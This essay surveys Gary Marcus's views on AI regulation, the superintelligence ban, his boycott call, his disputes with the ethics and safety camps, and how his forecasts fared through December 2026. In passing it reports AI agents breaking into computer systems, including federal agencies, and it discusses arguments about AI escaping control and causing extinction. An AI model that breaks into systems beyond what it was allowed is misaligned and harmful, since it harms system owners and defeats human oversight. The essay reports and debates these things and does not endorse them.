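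Most general reviews were favorable. *The New Yorker* called the book a polemic and put it on its list of the best books of 2024, while *Publishers Weekly* called it a "discerning treatise". Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, was much more critical in his *Washington Free Beacon* review, "AI in the Crosshairs". He thought Marcus had offered little evidence that AI fakes were worse than the distortions people already produce. He also argued that most of AI's faults came from its developers, who could fix those faults, as Google did after its Gemini model drew historically absurd pictures of America's founders.

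Marcus had anticipated that last point in the book, writing that companies often fix publicized errors, only for similar ones to appear. Rosen's stronger argument was that the largest companies wanted regulation because it would protect them from smaller competitors. He preferred guidelines that industry associations would write and enforce. But large companies can also dominate an association, which, unlike a government agency, doesn't answer to voters. Jewell argued in *Book Commentary*, in The Arts Fuse, that Marcus's regulations would in practice leave ordinary people with even less power.

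### The superintelligence ban and the boycott

Altman's agreement with Marcus at the Senate hearing did not last. By May 2025 Altman had abandoned his calls for caution, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). By September 2026 Congress still had not created the agency that both men had supported.

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a summary Marcus reposted, the bill would pause AI development in the United States and ban systems that matched or exceeded human cognitive performance, with 20 years in prison for violators. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed it the same day. He thought a permanent ban by one country was too broad and guaranteed to leave the United States behind. He also thought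 that measuring AI against human abilities was harder than the bill implied, and that the bill focused on hypothetical harms at the expense of current ones.

Marcus was open to a temporary pause, perhaps for several years, and repeated his call for an AI agency. He recommended wording from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute. Under Aguirre's proposal, companies could keep developing narrow tools and systems well below the frontier. They could develop more capable systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance" to an independent authority that they had enough control and oversight, and that the systems were sufficiently aligned, meaning that they reliably did what their designers or users intended.

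This went further than what he had told the Senate. In 2023 he wanted to restrict deployment, based mainly on the number of users, while research continued. Aguirre's wording restricts development, based on a system's intelligence, generality and autonomy. It could also work much like a ban. If Marcus is right that large language models are inherently untrustworthy, no company that relies on them could give high assurance, and the pause would last until somebody invented a different kind of AI. The main differences from the Sanders-Casar bill are that the authority could lift the restriction without a new act of Congress, and that companies would have a reason to work on meeting the conditions. A pause of several years by the United States alone could still leave the country behind, which was one of Marcus's objections to the ban.

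Six days later, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) appealed to the public instead of the government, asking people to stop using generative AI until the leading laboratories got their "house in order". He was reacting partly to Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who had written that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marcus still worried more about catastrophe than about extinction, but he took the lack of a plan seriously.

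Marcus wanted companies to stop building, "or at least deploying", what he called incorrigible AI, meaning AI that people cannot trust or align, and to stop giving such systems access to the internet. Instead, he recommended deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, and pointed out that no search engine had ever unexpectedly hacked a website on its own. Determinism makes a program easier to test, but it doesn't make the program correct. The trading program he described on EconTalk in 2014 lost a fortune because of an ordinary bug.

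Marcus called the boycott a "last but possibly necessary resort". "I have frankly lost faith in our government," he wrote. He recalled leaving the 2023 hearing optimistic because the senators seemed to want to act, but in his view nothing substantial had come to a vote since. He found White House policy opaque and too close to OpenAI, and objected that the administration had allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra without public comment. He said the model was harder to monitor. He told people who asked about China that it was time to make a deal. An agreement would remove the main objection to an American pause, if each country could check what the other was doing.

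### Lawsuits, voluntary promises and New York

Despite this loss of faith, Marcus kept arguing for regulation. Some investors and technology figures on the right, including David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale, had begun to present liability as an alternative. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) replied on September 17 that commercial aviation has and needs both liability and regulation.

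At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said that industries usually captured their regulators, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus supported lawsuits but thought they were too slow, since a case can take a decade or more. He also said existing law had gaps. It could deal with a false statement about one person, for example, but it wasn't designed for a foreign government that spreads billions of pieces of misinformation. By 2026, according to Marcus, Hawley supported both liability and regulation.

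Marcus's argument is stronger when the harm is very large. The threat of a lawsuit encourages a company to be careful only up to the amount it can afford to pay, and compensation is little use after a disaster that kills thousands of people. For smaller harms, such as defamation, Hawley's original idea has an advantage, because victims can sue without waiting for an agency to notice the problem.

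Later that month President Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax", signed an agreement on voluntary safety steps that largely let AI companies police themselves, the Associated Press reported (Izaguirre 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Marcus had rejected self-regulation in *Taming Silicon Valley*, arguing that "the fox can't guard the henhouse".

State and city governments were meanwhile considering their own rules. On October 5 the New York City Council questioned representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that the hearing followed several incidents in which AI agents had broken into computer systems, including some at federal agencies. Council Speaker Julie Menin wanted the testimony to help members write legislation, and called for protecting and rewarding whistleblowers.

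Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the council that the companies were racing to build technology they didn't know how to control. They called for outside oversight, as Marcus had at the Senate hearing, but some of them thought the danger was much greater than he did. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, testified that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction.

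## How the ethics and safety camps received Marcus

Marcus and Coxon both wanted outsiders to oversee the AI companies, but Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would soon do. He has partly agreed with both camps in this way since 2023. The ethics camp shares his dislike of AI hype and the safety camp shares his wish to slow AI down, but each has had some reason to think he was helping the wrong side.

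### The ethics camp's quarrel with the letter

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models, lists Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell as its authors. They replied to the letter on March 31, 2023, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

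They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves. But Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those ideas and steered the discussion toward imagined "powerful digital minds".

Their argument is also about responsibility. If the danger is a future machine mind, no company has done anything wrong yet, whereas a regulator can identify and penalize those who built and bought, for example, a hiring program that turns away qualified Black applicants. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also thought the letter's priorities suited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute.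 The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

The critics objected to the letter without naming Marcus, and he agreed with several of their points. Like Mitchell, he thought it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. Bender was glad that the signatories had asked about machines flooding the world with propaganda, which was Marcus's main worry, but called the questions after that "unhinged". Marcus had already accepted the complaint about hype as legitimate. He and the critics still differed over whether to sign. He did so despite his reservations, and the four wrote that they were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed.

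Marcus held that present and future dangers both deserve work. In a 2024 essay he listed covert racism, deepfakes, propaganda and discrimination in employment, insurance and housing among the harms already here, while urging governments to prepare for much more dangerous AI. Some measures would address both kinds of danger. For example, an outside expert with access to a model can look for racial bias and for signs that the model deceives its users. But legislators have limited time, and a bill aimed at one danger may do nothing about the other. Marcus objected to the Sanders-Casar bill partly because it concentrated on hypothetical harms.

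By September 2026 Marcus was making a large part of the ethics camp's argument himself. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that a decade of "Doomer" talk had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more whenever somebody warned that AI would kill everyone. He counted the pause letter, which he had signed, among the Doomers' publicity successes. He offered little evidence that the warnings caused the investment. Investors also had ordinary reasons to fund popular products, and may have believed the promises of AGI without caring about the warnings.

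Marcus and the ethics camp agree most clearly about corporate power. In a June 2023 interview carried by TerraDaily, he said that the big companies "calling the shots" were not necessarily interested in everybody else. He has named Bender, Mitchell, Abeba Birhane and Safiya Noble among the many researchers who have challenged large language models, and objected when a journalist treated him as a lone voice. In October 2026 he was preparing to argue alongside Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for criticizing unfair algorithms, in a public debate on whether generative AI does more harm than good.

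### Does skepticism encourage complacency?

The safety camp had a more personal complaint. It argued that governments have less reason to hurry if deep learning is about to hit a wall, so a prominent scientist who keeps predicting one may cause them to lose years of preparation.

The complaint gained force in March 2023, when a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with the safety camp, showed GPT-4 solving test prompts that Marcus had used to expose GPT-3's failings. To many readers it looked as if scaling had fixed the problems he had called fundamental. Marcus later replied that the published examples were presumably in the training data by then, and that solving a particular example doesn't remove the general weakness behind it. His objection is reasonable, and new examples can test it. But a critic who replaces each solved example with another also needs to say what result would change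 his mind.

Casey Newton, a technology journalist who belongs to neither camp, made a similar complaint about complacency in late 2024. Newton associated Marcus with the view that superintelligence was unlikely to arrive soon, "if ever", and that language models would fail like NFTs, the digital collectibles whose prices had collapsed. He called such skepticism a "phony comfort". He acknowledged that Marcus did not exactly say AI was fake, but thought Marcus's arguments were very useful to people who did.

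In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus denied holding the view Newton attributed to him. He expected AGI to come eventually and language models to survive as one tool among many. He also accused Newton of assuming that an overrated technology can't be dangerous. An army, for example, could choose its targets using a system that makes things up.

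In his best answer, Marcus said he would bet a lot that language models were reaching diminishing returns, but "I wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argued that if there was even a 5% chance he was wrong, governments should start preparing at once, because a global treaty tends to take a decade.

The arithmetic supports him if the possible loss is large. Suppose that preparing costs *C* and would fully prevent a loss of *L*, which has a 5% chance of occurring. Preparing is worthwhile on average if:

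0.05 × *L* > *C*

The loss therefore has to be more than 20 times the cost of preparation, or more than 40 times if preparation would work only half the time. A disaster that killed millions of people would easily meet either standard for most of the measures Marcus has proposed.

This shows that Marcus's skepticism is compatible with urgency, but Newton worried that somebody who reads only that language models are hitting a wall would learn about the 95% and miss the 5%. Marcus replied that skeptics like him document risks and are not known for comforting people. Newton agreed with him that AI needed its own regulator.

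Some people who expect disaster from AI have treated Marcus as a worthwhile partner. Liron Shapira invited him onto his podcast, Doom Debates, in May 2025 and credited him with an important role in the 2023 Senate hearing, though the two still disagreed enormously about the risk of extinction.

### Low p(doom), high p(dystopia)

In *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, the two debated whether p(doom) was about 50% or less than 1%. Marcus took the lower figure, arguing that people are genetically diverse, spread around the planet and resourceful, so AI might kill some of them but not all. He also doubted that AI would develop malice anytime soon.

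Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus raised his estimate to about 3% because of Elon Musk. While presenting the chatbot Grok 4, Musk had said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. Grok had also been producing antisemitic messages and praising Hitler, from which Marcus inferred that Musk's company mostly aligned its models by trial and error. He imagined a reckless billionaire giving poorly controlled AI command of a worldwide fleet of robots. He described the AI in this scenario as "not necessarily very smart", so his higher estimate did not reflect a higher opinion of the technology.

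Three percent is a large number by Marcus's own standards. He had defined a catastrophe as an incident that kills about 1% of humanity, and a 3% chance that everyone dies means three times as many expected deaths as one certain catastrophe of that size, even before counting future generations. His estimate also changed a lot in a month because of one company's behavior, so it can't have been very firm. Amanda Shendruk, who writes the newsletter Not-Ship, argued in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that all such estimates lack a basis in data and that the percentage sign makes them seem more authoritative than they are. Her criticism applies to Marcus's 3% as much as to Hubinger's 10%.

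That September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known members of the safety camp, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, humanity will go extinct. Marcus reviewed the book for *The Times Literary Supplement*. Max Tegmark had called it the most important book of the decade, and *The New York Times* had likened it to Scientology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus placed the truth somewhere in between and advised readers, "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." His main objection was again that people are too dispersed and resilient to die out. They would fight back against machines that tried to take over, though they might suffer casualties.

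The safety camp answers that a superintelligence wouldn't have to hate anyone. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* summarizes the theory behind the book as saying that a superintelligence's goals would be alien, and that keeping people alive wouldn't be the most efficient way to achieve them. Marcus's doubts about malice therefore miss part of the argument. Geographic dispersal protects people from a single war or epidemic, but it would help much less against a more capable opponent that kept going for years or took the land and energy survivors needed.

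In September 2026 Marcus replied that he had never seen anyone from that world give a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligence with a motive would wipe out the whole species. He thought the Doomers knew nothing about how war works. He praised the book as entertaining science fiction and a call to take AI risk seriously, but found its account of the extinction unconvincing. Asking for a mechanism is a fair response to people who are nearly certain of extinction, but a weaker answer to those who consider it merely possible. Marcus had conceded in 2023 that his failure to imagine a route proved little.

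That same month, Marcus summed up his position as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". A reader had suggested the second term in a comment on his July 2025 essay. By dystopia he meant a world damaged by AI-made pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on critical infrastructure. Someone who expects any superintelligence to kill everyone has good reason to want a permanent ban, but Marcus prefers a temporary pause because he thinks humanity would survive a failure and might benefit from a success.

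The journalist Josh Marshall found Marcus's middle position useful. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Marshall warned left-leaning critics against dismissing Coxon's testimony as industry propaganda. Marcus had called the testimony exaggerated but "plausible" as a description of how people at the laboratories think.

### The forecasts by December 2026

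Both camps' judgments depend partly on whether Marcus is right about the technology. His record varies with the subject:

| Subject | Forecast | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Deep learning was perhaps nearing diminishing returns (March 2022) | Wrong |
| Capability | Language models would show diminishing returns "now or very soon" (late 2024) | Wrong so far |
| Capability | AI would not be smarter than any individual person by the end of 2025 (April 2024) | Right |
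| Capability | Methods that allow verification would help mathematics more than other fields (2024) | Largely right |
| Reliability | Models would keep making things up | Right so far |
| Reliability | Cybercrime would increase (May 2023) | Right |
| Finance | No company would have a lasting technical lead, and profits would be scarce (August 2023) | Mostly right |
| Finance | High valuations would not last | Much too early |

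Marcus's financial forecasts have held up better than the word "dud" in his August 2023 headline about generative AI would suggest. He expected companies using similar methods and data to get into price wars. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) noted on November 13 that competition was fiercer, prices were lower and profits were still elusive. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had lost 29% of its value in six months, and the cloud company CoreWeave had lost 54%.

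But Marcus admitted that the valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. He also linked the fall to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and to the Democrats' midterm victory, neither of which was related to his 2023 argument. By his own account, investors were still expected to value Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion when it went public, a price that could be too high without the company being a dud.

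Marcus's predictions about AI capability have fared much worse. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. If even the experts were too cautious, Marcus's prediction of diminishing returns was further off.

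Mathematics is the clearest test because Marcus, in his reply to Newton, had listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses of GPT-3 that nobody had "remotely robustly solved". In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a belief about distances between points in the plane that mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) called the result "clearly impressive" but told readers to check the fine print. OpenAI released hundreds more results in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He said nobody could tell which, because OpenAI had not disclosed its method or failure rate.

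On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave several reasons not to conclude that AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and the proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had spent years building. The proof was also 250,000 pages long and, as far as Marcus knew, contained no new techniques. He compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a triumph of brute force that didn't generalize to much else.

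Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, or about 1,100 pages at the same number of lines per page. Claude had Alpöge's guidance, but no mathematician had managed a proof alone either. The role of Lean fits Marcus's long-standing preference for combining neural networks with symbolic tools. But a checker mainly verifies a proof that someone or something else has to find first. Claude did much of the work of finding this one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are a detour.

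Others have drawn the opposite lesson from the same comparison. When AI solved a famous problem about fluid flow in September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", which Scientific American took to mean a major change in how people think about machine intelligence. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026), a mathematical statistician who warns of extinction from AI, accused AI skeptics in general of frantically moving the goalposts. He did not name Marcus, and the charge would be unfair to Marcus on one point, because Marcus had said in 2024 that verifiable methods would help most in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

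How much else can be checked matters more. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. Marcus is probably right that this leaves out much of medicine and business, where results are slow or ambiguous. Mowshowitz, who is no skeptic, agreed in late November that AI was still remarkably bad at writing. Marcus's ten challenges to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, include writing at a Pulitzer Prize level and run until the end of 2027.

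Hacking, however, can be tested, because an attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, much as Lean accepts or rejects a proof. A wave of attacks in October 2026 was serious enough that some people called it "Black October", and Jason Clinton of Anthropic warned that things would get a lot worse before they got better. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) added the attacks to a list that included scams, deepfake pornography and surveillance, and thought one could easily argue that generative AI had been a net detriment to society.

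He had predicted some of this. In May 2023 he told CTech that cybercrime would increase and that AI agents writing code without understanding security would create "a bunch of security holes". Some of his other forecasts did less well. He had expected the 2024 US election to be a train wreck, but no AI-made fake is known to have decided it. He also warned in 2023 of market crashes, but he meant crashes caused by people misusing AI, unlike the sell-off of 2026.

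The attacks fit Marcus's policies better than his explanation of the danger. He wrote in September 2026 that the trouble with current machines was that they were "too unreliable", not that they were "too smart". An AI agent that breaks into a federal agency's computers may be unreliable from its owner's point of view, but it is good at hacking. A government that assumed AI was mediocre might check chatbots for false medical advice and overlook an AI's ability to hack. There is reason to let outside experts test for both before a release, whether or not Marcus was right that deep learning was hitting a wall.
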